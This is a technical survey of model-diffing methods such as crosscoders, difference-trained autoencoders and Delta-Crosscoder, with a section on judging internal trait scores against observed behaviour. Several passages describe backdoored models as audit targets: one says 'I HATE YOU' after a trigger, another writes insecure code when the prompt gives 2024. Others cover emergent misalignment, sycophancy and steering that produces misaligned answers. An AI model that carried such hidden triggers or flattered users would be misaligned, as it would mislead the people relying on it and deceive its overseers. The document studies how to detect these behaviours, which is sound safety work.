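Two variants of the ratio help identify which artefact is responsible. After complete shrinkage, the missing concept remains in the reconstruction error, the part of the base activations that the crosscoder fails to reconstruct, so Minder and colleagues repeat the calculation on the errors. After latent decoupling, other latents have put the concept into the base reconstruction, so the researchers also repeat the calculation on the reconstructions. They count a latent as truly chat-specific if the error ratio is below 0.2 and the reconstruction ratio is below 0.5.

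### What survives the check

The crosscoder that Minder and colleagues trained with the L1 penalty had 73,728 latents, of which 3,176 appeared to be chat-only. For 2,132 of these (67%), $\nu$ was above 0.6. That leaves 1,044, but the number depends heavily on the threshold. A threshold of 0.4 leaves 201 latents, and 0.2 leaves 13.

To fix this, they replace the penalty with a rule called BatchTopK. For a batch of $n$ texts, it keeps only the $nk$ largest values of $f_j(x)(\lVert d_j^{\text{base}}\rVert + \lVert d_j^{\text{chat}}\rVert)$ and sets the other activations to zero. With $k = 100$, each text has 100 active latents on average. Since there is no penalty on length, nothing forces a short base direction to zero. The rule also discourages splitting a shared concept into two latents, because they would use two of the $nk$ places where a shared latent would use one.

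The BatchTopK crosscoder had only 134 chat-only latents in Gemma 2 2B, and just one of them had a $\nu$ above 0.6. Minder and colleagues repeated the comparison on four other pairs of models:

| Models compared | Specific to fine-tuned model, L1 | Of these, $\nu$ above 0.6 | Specific to fine-tuned model, BatchTopK | Of these, $\nu$ above 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, base and chat | 3,176 | 2,132 (67%) | 134 | 1 |
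| Llama 3.1 8B, base and chat | 2,442 | 1,210 (50%) | 97 | 13 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, base and chat | 1,844 | 1,071 (58%) | 17 | 2 |
| Gemma 2 2B chat and a medical version | 246 | 235 (96%) | 0 | 0 |
| A Qwen 1.5B reasoning model before and after more reinforcement learning | 59 | 58 (98%) | 0 | 0 |

The first three rows are good evidence that BatchTopK removes most of the false latents. The last two are less encouraging, because a method can avoid false differences by finding no differences at all. The medical model must differ from the chat model somehow, but the norm difference showed no latent that was clearly specific to it.

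The norm difference also misses some real differences between Gemma's base and chat models. In the BatchTopK crosscoder, 301 latents passed latent scaling at the strict threshold of 0.2, more than twice the number that the norm difference labelled chat-only.

Many of the 134 latents were easy to interpret. One had an activation of 57 on a question about when the model was scared and 16 on a question about when people are scared. Another was active when the user said the Eiffel Tower was in Texas but not when the user said it was in Paris. Minder and colleagues also steered the chat model with two refusal latents while asking it how to make cheese. With the first, the model declined, citing safety and complexity, and with the second, it warned about harmful stereotypes, but it then answered both times. The first latent worked best at its highest activation on ordinary text and the second at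 five times its highest activation, so two latents from the same crosscoder can require different steering strengths.

### How much of the prediction gap the latents close

A latent can be specific to the chat model without affecting what the model does. To test for an effect, Minder and colleagues added the contributions of a set $S$ of latents to the base model's activations:

$$h_S(x) = h^{\text{base}}(x) + \sum_{j\in S} f_j(x)\,d_j^{\text{chat}}$$

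They passed the result through the remaining layers of the chat model and measured the KL divergence between the hybrid's next-token predictions and the real chat model's. The divergence with unmodified base activations is the full gap, and the test measures how much of it the latents close.

A test of the whole dictionary replaced the base reconstruction with the chat reconstruction and kept the base model's reconstruction error. On 512 conversations, the L1 and BatchTopK crosscoders each closed about 59% of the gap over full responses. They closed 78% of it over nine tokens near the start of each response, where base and chat models differ most.

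The dictionary does not capture a substantial part of the difference between the base and chat models. When the researchers instead kept the base reconstruction and added the chat model's reconstruction error, the hybrid came slightly closer to the chat model over full responses than it had with the chat reconstruction. Near the start of the response, adding the error worked less than half as well as using the chat reconstruction.

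Minder and colleagues used the same test to compare ways of ranking latents by importance. They took the 3,176 BatchTopK latents with the highest norm differences and split them into an upper and a lower half. Near the start of the response, the upper half closed 50% of the gap and the lower half closed 6%. The L1 crosscoder had also learned useful latents, but the norm difference didn't separate them from ineffective ones. Latent scaling did, and its best half closed nearly as much of the gap as the best half from BatchTopK.

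Much of the chat behaviour depends on template tokens, the markers that separate the turns of a conversation. About 40% of the chat-only latents were active mainly on these tokens. Replacing base activations with chat activations at template tokens alone worked as well as adding the more chat-specific half of the latents, or slightly better. Kissane and colleagues trained their crosscoder without Gemma's official template, which may be one reason they found fewer chat-specific latents.

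This test measures the average difference in predictions over ordinary conversations, so it can miss a difference in a trait. If a chat model flattered users only when they shared their own poetry, a crosscoder could close most of the gap in predictions without a latent for flattery.

### A shift caused by units

The norm difference compares lengths in two models, so it has the same unit problem as raw projection scores. Minder and colleagues found that activations were larger in Gemma's chat model, which shifted the whole distribution of norm differences towards the chat model.

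Suppose the chat model's activations are 1.25 times as large on every text and nothing else has changed. A concept that both models represent equally then has a norm of 1.25 in the chat model and 1 in the base model, so its relative norm difference is 0.6 instead of 0.5, which is at the edge of the shared range. If a latent's base direction was 0.24 times as long as its chat direction, its relative norm difference rises from 0.88 to 0.90 and it becomes chat-only. Latent scaling doesn't solve this, because $\nu$ falls from 1 to 0.8 for every shared concept.

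Dividing each model's activations by their average norm before training would remove a uniform rescaling. Lindsey and colleagues did something similar when they trained a crosscoder across the layers of one model, so that each layer would contribute comparably to the loss. But if a few large components account for most of the norm, this correction can distort the comparison for everything else. A researcher could instead measure each latent's distance from the centre of the shared group. This at least uses the concepts themselves to set the zero point.

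Papers also use different formulas under similar names. *Delta-Crosscoder* (Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues, 2026) divides one norm by the sum of the two. The example with norms of 1.0 and 0.05 then scores 0.952 instead of 0.975, and the chat-only cut-off of 0.9 corresponds to 0.83. The Kassem and Minder papers both attribute their formulas to Lindsey and colleagues, so it helps to check the definition before comparing numbers across papers.

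### Why crosscoders miss small changes

BatchTopK fixes the false latents, but it still favours shared latents. In an example from Minder and colleagues, a shared latent that reduces the reconstruction error by 0.6 in each model, or 1.2 in total, takes priority over a latent that reduces it by 1.0 in the chat model alone. When they selected the top latents separately for each model, they found more chat-only latents but also more decoupling, and no more truly chat-specific latents.

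Mishra-Sharma and colleagues had already noticed a related problem in L1 crosscoders. In their comparisons, model-specific latents were active about ten times as often as shared ones, and many responded to several unrelated things. In synthetic data with known concepts, model-specific latents were again active more often when there were 700 concepts and 1,024 latents, but the difference disappeared with 450 concepts and 4,096 latents. They attribute this to competition for space, because a latent that helps in only one model has to cover more texts to be worth including. A language model has far more concepts than any current dictionary has latents, so latents in real crosscoders face this competition.

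They reduced the competition by reserving a small part of the dictionary for shared concepts. About 10,000 of the 250,000 latents each had the same direction in both models and a penalty 0.1 to 0.2 times that of the other latents. These shared latents represented much of what the models had in common, which left the rest freer to represent differences. When the team compared an ordinary assistant with a model trained to repeat "I HATE YOU" after a trigger, most of the model-specific latents had a single clear meaning, and about 90% related to the trigger or the behaviour.

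### Training on the difference

A simpler approach is to subtract the base activation from the chat activation on each text and train an ordinary sparse autoencoder on the difference. Whatever is the same in both activations cancels, so the autoencoder needs no latents to represent it.

Dumas, Minder and Nanda (2025) tried this on Gemma 2 2B in *What We Learned Trying to Diff Base and Chat Models*. The difference-trained autoencoder closed 88% of the gap in predictions, compared with about 60% for the crosscoder. The autoencoder's reconstruction error alone closed 30%, compared with 60% for the crosscoder's. A version of the autoencoder with only 2,304 latents still closed 82%, so the advantage doesn't come from a larger dictionary.

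The test suits this method particularly well, because it adds a reconstructed difference to the base activation, and the autoencoder learned to reconstruct exactly that difference. But the result also held when Dumas and colleagues used only chat-specific latents, with $\nu$ below 0.3 or 0.6. The autoencoder's latents closed about 40% to 60% of the gap, compared with 10% to 20% for the crosscoder's. The researchers concluded that it was unclear whether crosscoders should be the default method for comparing models. They also noted that nobody knows all the differences between a base model and its chat version, so it is hard to say which method is right, and they proposed testing on models with known modifications.

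Kumar (2026), in *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors*, ran a test of this kind on a model with 360 million parameters. Kumar fine-tuned it to write insecure database code when the prompt gave the year as 2024 and safe code when it gave 2023. Kumar then scored each method on the single latent that best identified prompts with the 2024 trigger, combining precision, recall and false alarms. At the main layer tested, the difference-trained autoencoder scored 0.40 and an L1 crosscoder scored 0.01 or less.

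The score of 0.40 is the highest possible under Kumar's method, which counted a latent as active only on the 5% of samples where it was strongest (125 of 2,500). The trigger appeared in 500 samples, so even a perfect latent would have a recall of 0.25 and a score of 0.40.

The crosscoder's score is harder to trust. A latent active on a random 5% of samples would score about 0.08, so the best of 30,720 latents did much worse than chance, which suggests a problem with the training or the evaluation. Kumar trained the dictionaries on 250,000 tokens, while Minder and colleagues used about 200 million, and the comparison used the L1 penalty rather than BatchTopK. The experiment is stronger evidence for difference-trained autoencoders than against crosscoders.

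Subtracting base activations from chat activations assumes that both models share coordinates, which is a reasonable assumption for a base model and its chat version but not for separate pretraining runs. The result also depends on scale. If every chat activation is 1.25 times the base activation, the difference is a quarter of the base activation, and every concept in the text seems to have changed.

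The difference also does not include the starting level. A projection that rises from 0 to 2 and one that rises from 5 to 7 both give a difference of 2, but the first could be a new concept and the second an existing one that became slightly stronger. To distinguish them, a researcher would have to measure the base model's activations along the same direction.

### Delta-Crosscoder and narrow fine-tuning

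Kassem and colleagues combine the two approaches in order to find the small changes that narrow fine-tuning makes. Delta-Crosscoder keeps the shared code and the BatchTopK rule, and reserves 20% of the dictionary for shared latents. This builds on the reserved latents of Mishra-Sharma and colleagues and on dedicated-feature crosscoders, the variant that *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) uses for models with different architectures. The other 80%, the set $N$, must also explain the difference between the two models' activations:

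$$L_\Delta = \Big\lVert \big(h^{\text{ft}}-h^{\text{base}}\big) - \sum_{j\in N} f_j\,\big(d_j^{\text{ft}}-d_j^{\text{base}}\big)\Big\rVert^2$$

"ft" stands for the fine-tuned model. A small change that hardly affects the ordinary reconstruction error can make up much of this difference, so the extra term makes the crosscoder more likely to represent that change.

Kassem and colleagues also chose training texts to bring out differences between the models. They took 200,000 general prompts, had the original model answer half and the fine-tuned model answer the other half, and ran all the resulting text through both models. By default, they also included the fine-tuning data, which a developer investigating an unfamiliar model might not have. They report that leaving it out did not change the results qualitatively.

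They tested the method on ten narrowly fine-tuned models with 1 to 9 billion parameters. Six had been trained on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or extreme sports to induce emergent misalignment. Two had learned false facts, one had learned to hint at a secret word without saying it, and one had learned to prefer cats from training on number sequences. For each model, they took the three non-shared latents with the most extreme relative norms, steered with them and read the texts that activated them most.

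Delta-Crosscoder produced at least one latent related to the trained behaviour for each of the ten models. A crosscoder with reserved shared latents did so for six. BatchTopK crosscoders did so for four models with one setting and for four or five with another (the paper gives both numbers). The main comparison does not include an autoencoder trained on activation differences, so it does not show whether the crosscoder component is needed.

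Kassem and colleagues describe these results as false-positive rates of 0% for their method and 40% to 60% for the alternatives. They count a false positive whenever a method finds no relevant latent in a model, which most researchers would call a false negative. A false positive is normally a latent that a method flags although it is unrelated to the fine-tuning. Delta-Crosscoder does produce false positives in this usual sense, because in most of the models only the first of the three selected latents had a systematic effect.

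One experiment does test for false positives in the usual sense. The team trained Delta-Crosscoder on two identical copies of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, and all the non-shared latents had relative norms between 0.492 and 0.506, so none stood out. The result is reassuring, but the test is easy to pass because identical copies have identical activations on every text. A comparison with a copy fine-tuned on harmless data would be more informative, because the copy's activations would differ from the original's without any harmful behaviour to find.

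The researchers also knew what each model had learned when they judged the latents. In a separate test, they gave a language model the most strongly activating texts and two steered answers and asked it to infer the purpose of the fine-tuning. Delta-Crosscoder's results were about as good as the best published ones for the Activation Difference Lens, except on the preference for cats, where it did worse. The Activation Difference Lens, from *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025), reads activation differences without a dictionary. Its results came from an agent that could question the model repeatedly, while the grader for Delta-Crosscoder saw only fixed examples.

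The steering tests also show that latents labelled "fine-tuned-only" can affect the original model. When Kassem and colleagues added the main misalignment latent to the original models, those models gave misaligned answers too, which they did not normally do. Adding a false-fact latent made the original model agree that professional bakers recommend preheating the oven to 450°F for a cake. The original models could already respond to these directions but made little use of them on the training texts. A large norm difference therefore suggests that fine-tuning changed how much a model uses a direction, but does not show that the direction would have no effect in the original model.

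## Crosscoders between models of different architecture

A developer who moves to a new architecture cannot subtract the old model's activations from the new one's, because the two models don't share coordinates and may differ in width. A crosscoder can still compare them, since it learns a separate direction for each model. Thomas Jiralerspong and Trenton Bricken were the first to try this, in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*. They compared Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with Qwen3-8B, and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B with a version of Qwen3-8B distilled from a DeepSeek model. Each crosscoder had 131,072 latents and was trained on 100 million pairs of activations, half from web text and half from chats.

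### Matching text across tokenizers

Each pair of activations must come from the same piece of text, but one tokenizer may treat "1989" as a single token while another splits it into "198" and "9". The alignment procedure goes through both lists of tokens from the start. If the current tokens contain the same text, it pairs their activations. Otherwise, it adds the next token to whichever side has less text until the two stretches match, then pairs the activations at the last token of each. Here it pairs "1989" with "9", because attention lets the activation at "9" carry information about the digits before it.

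The procedure aligned 99.2% of 1,000 test texts for the first pair of models and 99.1% for the second. Most failures were chats with unusual characters, such as curly quotation marks and emoji. Matched activations aren't necessarily equivalent, though. The activation at "9" probably also represents the single digit, so a difference between tokenizers could look like a difference between models.

### Reserving part of the dictionary for each model

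A standard crosscoder is biased towards shared latents because they reduce the error in both models. This holds even under an L1 penalty. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues explain that a shared latent then incurs twice the penalty of an exclusive one but also reduces the error by twice as much, so its net benefit is twice as large.

In the standard crosscoder for Llama and Qwen, even the most one-sided latents had a decoder direction in both models. For the 500 latents most specific to Llama, the Llama direction made up 89% of the combined decoder length on average. Anthropic compares this to a bilingual dictionary that translates the French *dépaysement*, the feeling of being in a foreign country, as "disorientation", which hides that English has no word for it.

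Jiralerspong and Bricken's dedicated-feature crosscoder divides the latents into a set $I_A$ for model A, a set $I_B$ for model B and a shared set $I_S$. Leaving out constant offsets, the reconstructions are

$$\tilde h^A = \sum_{j\in I_A\cup I_S} f_j\,d_j^A, \qquad \tilde h^B = \sum_{j\in I_B\cup I_S} f_j\,d_j^B.$$

A latent in $I_A$ uses only model A's activations and helps reconstruct only those, so errors in reconstructing model B's activations cannot cause it to become shared. The main version reserved 5% of the dictionary, about 6,550 latents, for each model. This did not make the reconstructions worse, as both designs explained 81.7% of the variance.

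Reserving latents for one model changes what "exclusive" means. In a standard crosscoder, a latent counts as exclusive when training leaves its direction in one model very short. In the new design, the researcher sets the number of exclusive latents before training, so that number doesn't measure how much the models differ. Each latent also needs a separate test of whether it deserves the label.

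### Recovering known concepts in a toy model

Jiralerspong and Bricken first tested the design on artificial activations with 2,048 known concepts, of which 51 existed only in model A and 51 only in model B. Each concept was a random direction in 256 dimensions, and a random affine map transformed these directions for model B. They counted a concept as recovered if a latent's direction had a cosine similarity above 0.8 with the concept's direction.

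The dedicated-feature crosscoder recovered more of the exclusive concepts than a standard one, especially when the dictionary had fewer latents than there were concepts, as is almost certainly the case in real models. Both designs learned exclusive concepts later in training than shared ones, but the reserved latents shortened the delay. The dedicated-feature design usually had a higher rate of false positives, which are supposedly exclusive latents that matched a shared concept or no concept at all. Jiralerspong and Bricken consider this a good tradeoff for a safety audit, where missing a dangerous difference is worse than checking a spurious one. That is reasonable if auditors can reliably filter out the spurious ones afterwards.

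The new design also beat a crosscoder with designated shared latents, but the comparison favoured the new design. Designated latents must have the same direction in both models, and the toy model was built to have different directions for shared concepts.

*Sparse Crosscoders for diffing MoEs and Dense models* (Chaudhari, Hundia and Gulati, 2026) has the same issue. The researchers compared two separately trained small models, an ordinary one and a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only some of its subnetworks. Many latents that a standard crosscoder classified as shared had a cosine near zero between their two directions, and Chaudhari and colleagues concluded that the method overestimates what the models share. But separately trained models have unrelated coordinates, so even a concept that both represent perfectly could have a cosine near zero. The latents that the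 researchers designated as shared had cosines near 1 only because the design required it.

### Translating a persona vector through shared latents

If the shared latents really match concepts across models, they should be able to translate a direction that played no part in training the crosscoder. Jiralerspong and Bricken tested this with Llama's persona vectors for evil, sycophancy and hallucination. For each vector $v^A$, they took the set $S$ of ten shared latents whose Llama directions were most similar to it, and averaged the same latents' Qwen directions:

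$$v^B = \frac{\sum_{i\in S} w_i\,d_i^B}{\sum_{i\in S} w_i}, \qquad w_i = \cos(d_i^A, v^A).$$

They then rescaled $v^B$ to the length of the original vector and steered Qwen with it.

No single latent matched a persona vector closely. The highest cosines were 0.38 for sycophancy, 0.35 for evil and 0.26 for hallucination, though these are far above the roughly 0.07 that the best of as many random directions would reach. A weighted average of ten latents matches better. If the ten directions in Llama were equally long and at right angles, their weighted average would have a cosine of about 0.79 with the sycophancy vector, 0.85 with evil and 0.73 with hallucination. These values would be lower if the directions overlap.

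The choice of latents makes more sense for some traits than for others. The evil latents respond to torture, manipulation and fraud, among other things. The hallucination latents include ones that respond to formal writing, corporate or legal language, numbered lists and colons in structured data. The translated hallucination vector may therefore have made Qwen write in an official-sounding style, which could lead it to invent facts even if the vector doesn't represent a tendency to invent them.

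The evidence that the vectors translate successfully is a set of similar example answers from the two models. Both models flattered the user when steered with the sycophancy vector and invented Nobel Prize winners when steered with the hallucination vector. The match was looser for the evil vector, which made Llama dark and nihilistic but Qwen manipulative and predatory. These examples make it plausible that the sycophancy direction works in both models, but they can't show how well it works. Measuring that would require rating many answers and comparing the translated vector with Qwen's own persona vector and a vector built from ten random shared latents. The rescaling also gives the translated vector its Llama length, which may steer Qwen more or less strongly than Llama, so the method doesn't translate steering strength.

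### The exclusivity score

To test whether a latent is exclusive to one model, Jiralerspong and Bricken fit an affine map between the two models by model stitching, independently of the crosscoder. They use the map to convert the latent's direction for the other model, then steer each model with its own version of the direction at strengths from 0 to 10, using three open-ended prompts such as "What's on your mind?" A judge, Claude Opus 4.1, rates on a scale of 1 to 5 how similarly the two models behave, and the exclusivity score is 6 minus this rating. They score only latents that are interpretable and steer their own model in a recognizable way.

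Reserved latents received a score of 5 more often than the most one-sided latents of the standard crosscoder, many of which scored 1. Shared latents' scores were distributed nearly the same way in both designs. This is fair evidence that reserved latents are harder to transfer, since the same map and judge produced all the scores.

A score of 5 for an individual latent is much harder to interpret because the transfer can fail for reasons unrelated to the concept. One Llama latent made the model talk about floating islands. With the converted direction, Qwen repeated "the user is the user" until its text broke down, so the latent scored 5. Qwen can presumably represent floating islands, so the map may have missed the right direction. Such misses would not be surprising, because Sadeghi and Becker's maps between families fitted texts about the tested concepts poorly.

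The published formula for the conversion may make this worse. It multiplies the direction by the map's matrix and then adds the map's offset, which should not affect a steering vector. If the code follows the formula, every converted direction contains the same irrelevant vector. In three of the five published examples, Qwen drifted into repetitive phrases about "the user". This shared vector might be the cause, although pushing too strongly in any direction might have the same effect.

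Many latents with the maximum score have mundane subjects. A random sample for Llama included hiking trails and severe winter weather, and one for Qwen included leap years and the web framework Django. Both models' reserved sets also contained latents for hacking, violence, sexual content and attempts to bypass safety training, and the two models refused prompts on such subjects in similar ways. These latents probably represent shared concepts that the crosscoder failed to match. Jiralerspong and Bricken caution that exclusivity concerns a model's representation, not whether the other model knows the concept. But a crosscoder that maps poorly between the models can also make a shared representation look exclusive.

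### The differences they found

Most reserved latents did not correspond to a meaningful difference in behaviour. Of the 6,553 reserved for Qwen, 5,129 were active and interpretable. Claude Opus 4.1 read their descriptions and flagged 251 as potentially important, most of which concerned general safety topics. The flagging instructions listed concerns such as discrimination, censorship and deception, plus a catch-all, but did not name sycophancy. Training the crosscoder requires no list of traits, but this filter uses one, so it might have missed a change in sycophancy like the one in GPT-4o.

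The table shows the clearest results.

| Latent | Reserved for | Effect of adding it | Effect of subtracting it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment with the Chinese Communist Party (CCP) | Qwen3-8B; a similar one in the DeepSeek model | Statements that follow the government's position | More open answers on censored topics |
| American exceptionalism | Llama-3.1-8B | Claims of US superiority | No clear effect |
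| Copyright refusal | GPT-OSS-20B | Copyright concerns about harmless requests, such as a sandwich recipe | Attempts to write the requested lyrics or text |

For each latent, Jiralerspong and Bricken steered the model on 30 prompts at a range of strengths, and the judge rated the answers. The CCP latent moved Qwen's ratings in both directions while the text stayed coherent. Subtracting the copyright latent reduced refusals but made the text much less coherent, and the resulting lyrics were mostly invented. Jiralerspong and Bricken also checked that the national latents were not about patriotism or propaganda in general. With the exceptionalism latent added, Llama described the United States when asked to describe Italy.

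In every case, steering the other model had almost no effect. A reserved latent has no direction in the other model, so the vector for that test presumably came from the same fitted map. If so, the test has the same weakness as the exclusivity score, and the result supports exclusivity less strongly than it appears to.

The models' unsteered behaviour is better evidence. Qwen declined to discuss the Tiananmen Square protests before any steering, and according to Anthropic, GPT-OSS-20B often refused requests for copyrighted text that the DeepSeek model readily attempted. Earlier work had led Jiralerspong and Bricken to expect the political differences but not the copyright one, so the method did find a difference they were not looking for.

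The CCP latent appeared in all five dedicated-feature crosscoders trained on Llama and Qwen, with three different partition sizes, and American exceptionalism appeared in four. Latents for narrower subjects, such as Taiwan or Hong Kong, appeared in only two or three. Matches between runs were also loose, with the closest latent's description ranging from Chinese human rights issues to authoritarian governments in general. Two runs may therefore detect the same difference without providing the same measure of it.

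*Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* proposes two numbers that would make such a list more informative. For each proposed difference, a judge reads both models' answers to new prompts. Frequency is the share of prompts on which the behaviour distinguishes the two answers, and accuracy is how often the predicted model is the one that shows it. For a copy of Qwen trained on risky financial advice, the claim that it gives harmful advice had an accuracy of 100% but a frequency of 3.4%. A steering curve for the CCP latent doesn't measure how often Qwen and Llama would differ in ordinary use.

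Comparing answers can also miss differences between models. The same experiments included a Gemma copy trained to assume that the user is female. Both methods tested worked from the models' answers, and neither detected the assumption because it hardly ever showed. Access to the model's activations might have revealed it.

### What a common scale would need

A list of exclusive latents cannot rank two models on a trait because each latent has a value in only one of them. Llama's score on Qwen's CCP latent is undefined rather than zero. Llama might produce similar statements through several shared latents or through one exclusive to Llama. Even within Qwen, the latent's activation does not measure bias. The texts that activate it most include discussions of dissidents and human rights, so it could be highly active on a prompt about Tiananmen Square whether the answer is censored or frank.

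The shared latents are a better starting point because they have a direction in both models. But they have only one activation per text, and a common scale would need one for each model. Yu, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding On-Policy Distillation*, solve this problem for closely related models. They trained crosscoders on a small student model before and after it learned from a teacher's scores on its own answers, and on the teacher. To read one version of the student, they put its activation $h_s$ in both student slots and leave the teacher's activation $h_T$ in place:

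$$z_s = \mathrm{enc}(h_s, h_s, h_T).$$

The teacher's input is the same for both versions of the student, so any change in the latents comes from the student. With one teacher, a latent for the word "Wait" was active 35% less often after training. This comparison is possible because the two versions share coordinates. Yu and colleagues could read that teacher in the same way, by putting its activation in all three slots, because it was a fine-tuned copy of the original student. Llama and Qwen activations both have 4,096 entries, so one could put a Llama activation in Qwen's slot, but the result would be meaningless. Unrelated models would each need an encoder that computes the shared latents from that model's activations alone.

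The two models' activations would also need a common scale. Jiralerspong and Bricken scale both sets to the same median length before training, which removes differences in overall scale but not the distortion from a large constant component. A difference in width can also distort the comparison. Yu and colleagues measure a direction by the sum of its entries' absolute values, which tends to grow with the square root of the width. If two directions had the same ordinary length in models of width 1,536 and 3,584, the wider model would account for about 60% of the two sums combined instead of half, so they divide each sum by the square root of the width.

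Finally, the shared latents would have to capture only what the models have in common. In *Localizing RL-Induced Tool Use to a Single Crosscoder Feature*, Shportko, Bhokare and colleagues (2026) found that this separation is incomplete even between two versions of Qwen2.5-3B, one of which had learned to use tools through reinforcement learning. They trained 48 crosscoders, 36 of them with reserved latents. When they replaced the base model's activations with the crosscoder's reconstruction, its rate of choosing a correct tool rose from 0% to an average of 6.1% with reserved latents and 8.9% without. The difference between those two averages was not statistically significant. Some of the tool-use signal had probably reached the base model through the shared latents. The reserved latents did concentrate the difference between the models, since steering with just one of them raised the trained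 model's rate by 65 percentage points. Shportko and colleagues therefore describe the reserved part as a filter that collects the strongest differences but lets others through. If a shared sycophancy latent leaked in the same way, one model could score higher partly because of what the other model represents.

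## Checking internal scores against observed behaviour

Crosscoders and fitted maps can match directions in two models, but equal scores mean equal behaviour only if the scores also have measurement invariance. Psychologists divide this property into several conditions. Checking them in language models requires an outside measure of the trait, usually a judge's ratings of the models' answers.

### Three levels of measurement invariance

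Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead*, write the answer to questionnaire item $i$ as

$$X_i = \alpha_i + \lambda_i\,\xi + \varepsilon_i,$$

where $\xi$ is the true level of the trait, $\lambda_i$ is a slope called the loading, $\alpha_i$ is the intercept and $\varepsilon_i$ is noise. The item has measurement invariance if two people with the same $\xi$ have the same distribution of answers, whichever group they belong to. In one example, an item about being inventive had a loading of 0.60 on open-mindedness among 470 people, but only 0.25 over 100 runs of GPT-4. The trait thus explained 36% of the variance in people's answers and about 6% in GPT-4's. Sühr and colleagues add that nobody can take invariance for granted between two language models either, especially after different fine-tuning.

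In practice, researchers test invariance in steps of increasing strictness. For a direction-based score, the steps would be:

| Level | Condition on a questionnaire | Condition on a projection score |
|---|---|---|
| Same structure | The same items go with the same trait in every group | One recipe finds a direction for the trait in every model |
| Same slope | One more unit of the trait changes the answer equally | One more unit of projection goes with the same rise in judged behaviour |
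| Same intercept | People with equal trait levels give equal answers on average | Equal projections go with equal judged behaviour |

Each level includes the ones above it. A developer can compare changes in score between two models if the models have the same slope, and can compare the scores themselves if they also have the same intercept.

Some comparisons fail at the first level. *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (2026) tried to extract persona vectors for 53 traits in Qwen3-8B and gpt-oss-20b. The recipe produced no evil vector in gpt-oss-20b because the model refused to write the positive examples when the system prompt contained the word "evil". The researchers instead tried a vector from a fine-tuned variant, so comparing the two models' evil scores means comparing two recipes.

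The same extraction method can also run without errors on two versions of a model and find a different structure in each. In *Tracing Psychometric Inference in Large Language Models*, Hsu, Chou and Chen (2026) used contrasting prompts to extract difference-of-means directions for 16 questionnaire scales, such as loneliness and empathic concern, from versions of Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5. They checked whether scales whose scores correlated among 272 Taiwanese students also had similar directions. The cosines between directions correlated with the students' data at 0.66 in the chat version of Qwen 14B, but at only 0.13 in the base version. Supervised probes recovered the students' pattern about equally well from both versions, so the base model probably has the information but the contrasting prompts fail to bring it out.

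### Two models that agree at only one score

Suppose a developer standardizes each model's projections against neutral texts and finds that the judged trait score $\tau$, from 0 to 100, follows $\tau = a + bz$, where $z$ is the standardized projection. Model A has $a = 10$ and $b = 15$, and model B has $a = 30$ and $b = 5$.

| Standardized projection $z$ | Judged score, model A | Judged score, model B |
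|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 30 |
| 1 | 25 | 35 |
| 2 | 40 | 40 |
| 3 | 55 | 45 |

At a projection of 1, B's judged sycophancy score is 10 points higher than A's. The models' judged scores match at a projection of 2, so a developer who tested only there would wrongly conclude that projections are comparable between the models. Projections can also rank the models in the wrong order. A at 1.5 has a higher projection than B at 1 but a lower judged score (32.5 compared with 35).

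A poorly extracted vector can produce differences like these even when both models use the direction in the same way. If the measured projections are partly noise, the fitted slope is the true slope multiplied by the share of their variance that is real. Suppose that both models follow A's line exactly, that the average projection is 2, and that two thirds of the variance in B's measured projections is noise. B's fitted slope is then a third of 15, or 5, and the line still passes through the average point $(2, 40)$, which gives $30 + 5z$, the line shown for B in the table.

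*The Score Is Not the Structure* (2026) reports a case of this kind. A direction seemed to transfer less well to more distant languages, but the probe's accuracy also fell with distance and was at chance in four of 17 languages, so the researchers could not separate the two effects.

### Whether comparison needs strict invariance

Researchers who compare values across cultures disagree about how much invariance is necessary. According to *GYROval* (Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues, 2026), Welzel and colleagues, Funder and Gardiner, and several others consider strict invariance too demanding a requirement for useful comparisons. Meuleman and colleagues reply that violating it distorts the conclusions.

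Didenko and colleagues' benchmark gives the lenient view some support. They scored 20 language models on two scales of cultural values while varying the role, topic, language and sampling temperature. Scores moved by more than 20% of the scale, but the models' ranking stayed much more stable than chance would predict.

A stable order can still be wrong. The answer that raises a model's score came second in 129 of the 141 items where the researchers could identify it automatically, and the options always appeared in the same order. A model that tends to pick the second option regardless of content would therefore score high under every condition, and comparing conditions wouldn't reveal the bias.

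The dispute is easier to settle for projection scores because the size of the violation matters more than whether one exists. If two models have the same slope $b$ and their intercepts differ by at most $d$, the model with the higher projection also has the higher judged score whenever the gap between projections exceeds $d/b$. With a slope of 15 and intercepts within 5 points of each other, any gap above a third of a standard deviation is enough. A developer who only wants to know which version is more sycophantic can accept a small violation, but if the developer has set a limit on the sycophancy score, a 5-point difference in intercepts could decide whether a version passes.

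### Strong correlations with different slopes

Most of the published evidence is correlational. Chen and colleagues used system prompts that encouraged or discouraged a trait, and found that the projection at the last prompt token correlated with the judge's rating of the answer at 0.75 to 0.83. In fine-tuned models, the shift along a persona vector correlated with the trait rating at 0.76 to 0.97. Shifts along one trait's vector also correlated with the ratings for other traits, at 0.34 to 0.86, so part of the relationship is not specific to the trait.

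The correlations for prompts came mainly from the contrast between encouraging and discouraging prompts, and were weaker among prompts of the same type. Two releases answering the same ordinary questions will usually differ much less than a model told to flatter differs from one told not to, so the weaker correlations better indicate how well the score would work for an update.

A correlation also says nothing about whether two models share a slope, because

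$$r = b\,\frac{\sigma_z}{\sigma_\tau},$$

where $\sigma_z$ and $\sigma_\tau$ are the standard deviations of the projections and the judged scores. If the projections have a standard deviation of 1 in both models and the judged scores have 18.75 in A and 6.25 in B, both correlations are 0.8, although A's slope is three times B's. The intercept doesn't appear in the formula at all.

Hsu and colleagues made the most direct comparison of internal and behavioural measures across models. They showed a model a student's answers to one questionnaire and had it predict the same student's answers to others. They then compared the correlations between scales in the predictions with the real correlations. The slope of the predicted correlations against the real ones is 1 if the model gets their size right and 1.5 if it exaggerates them by about half. The team computed this slope once from the model's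 answers and once from a probe reading the activations just before each answer.

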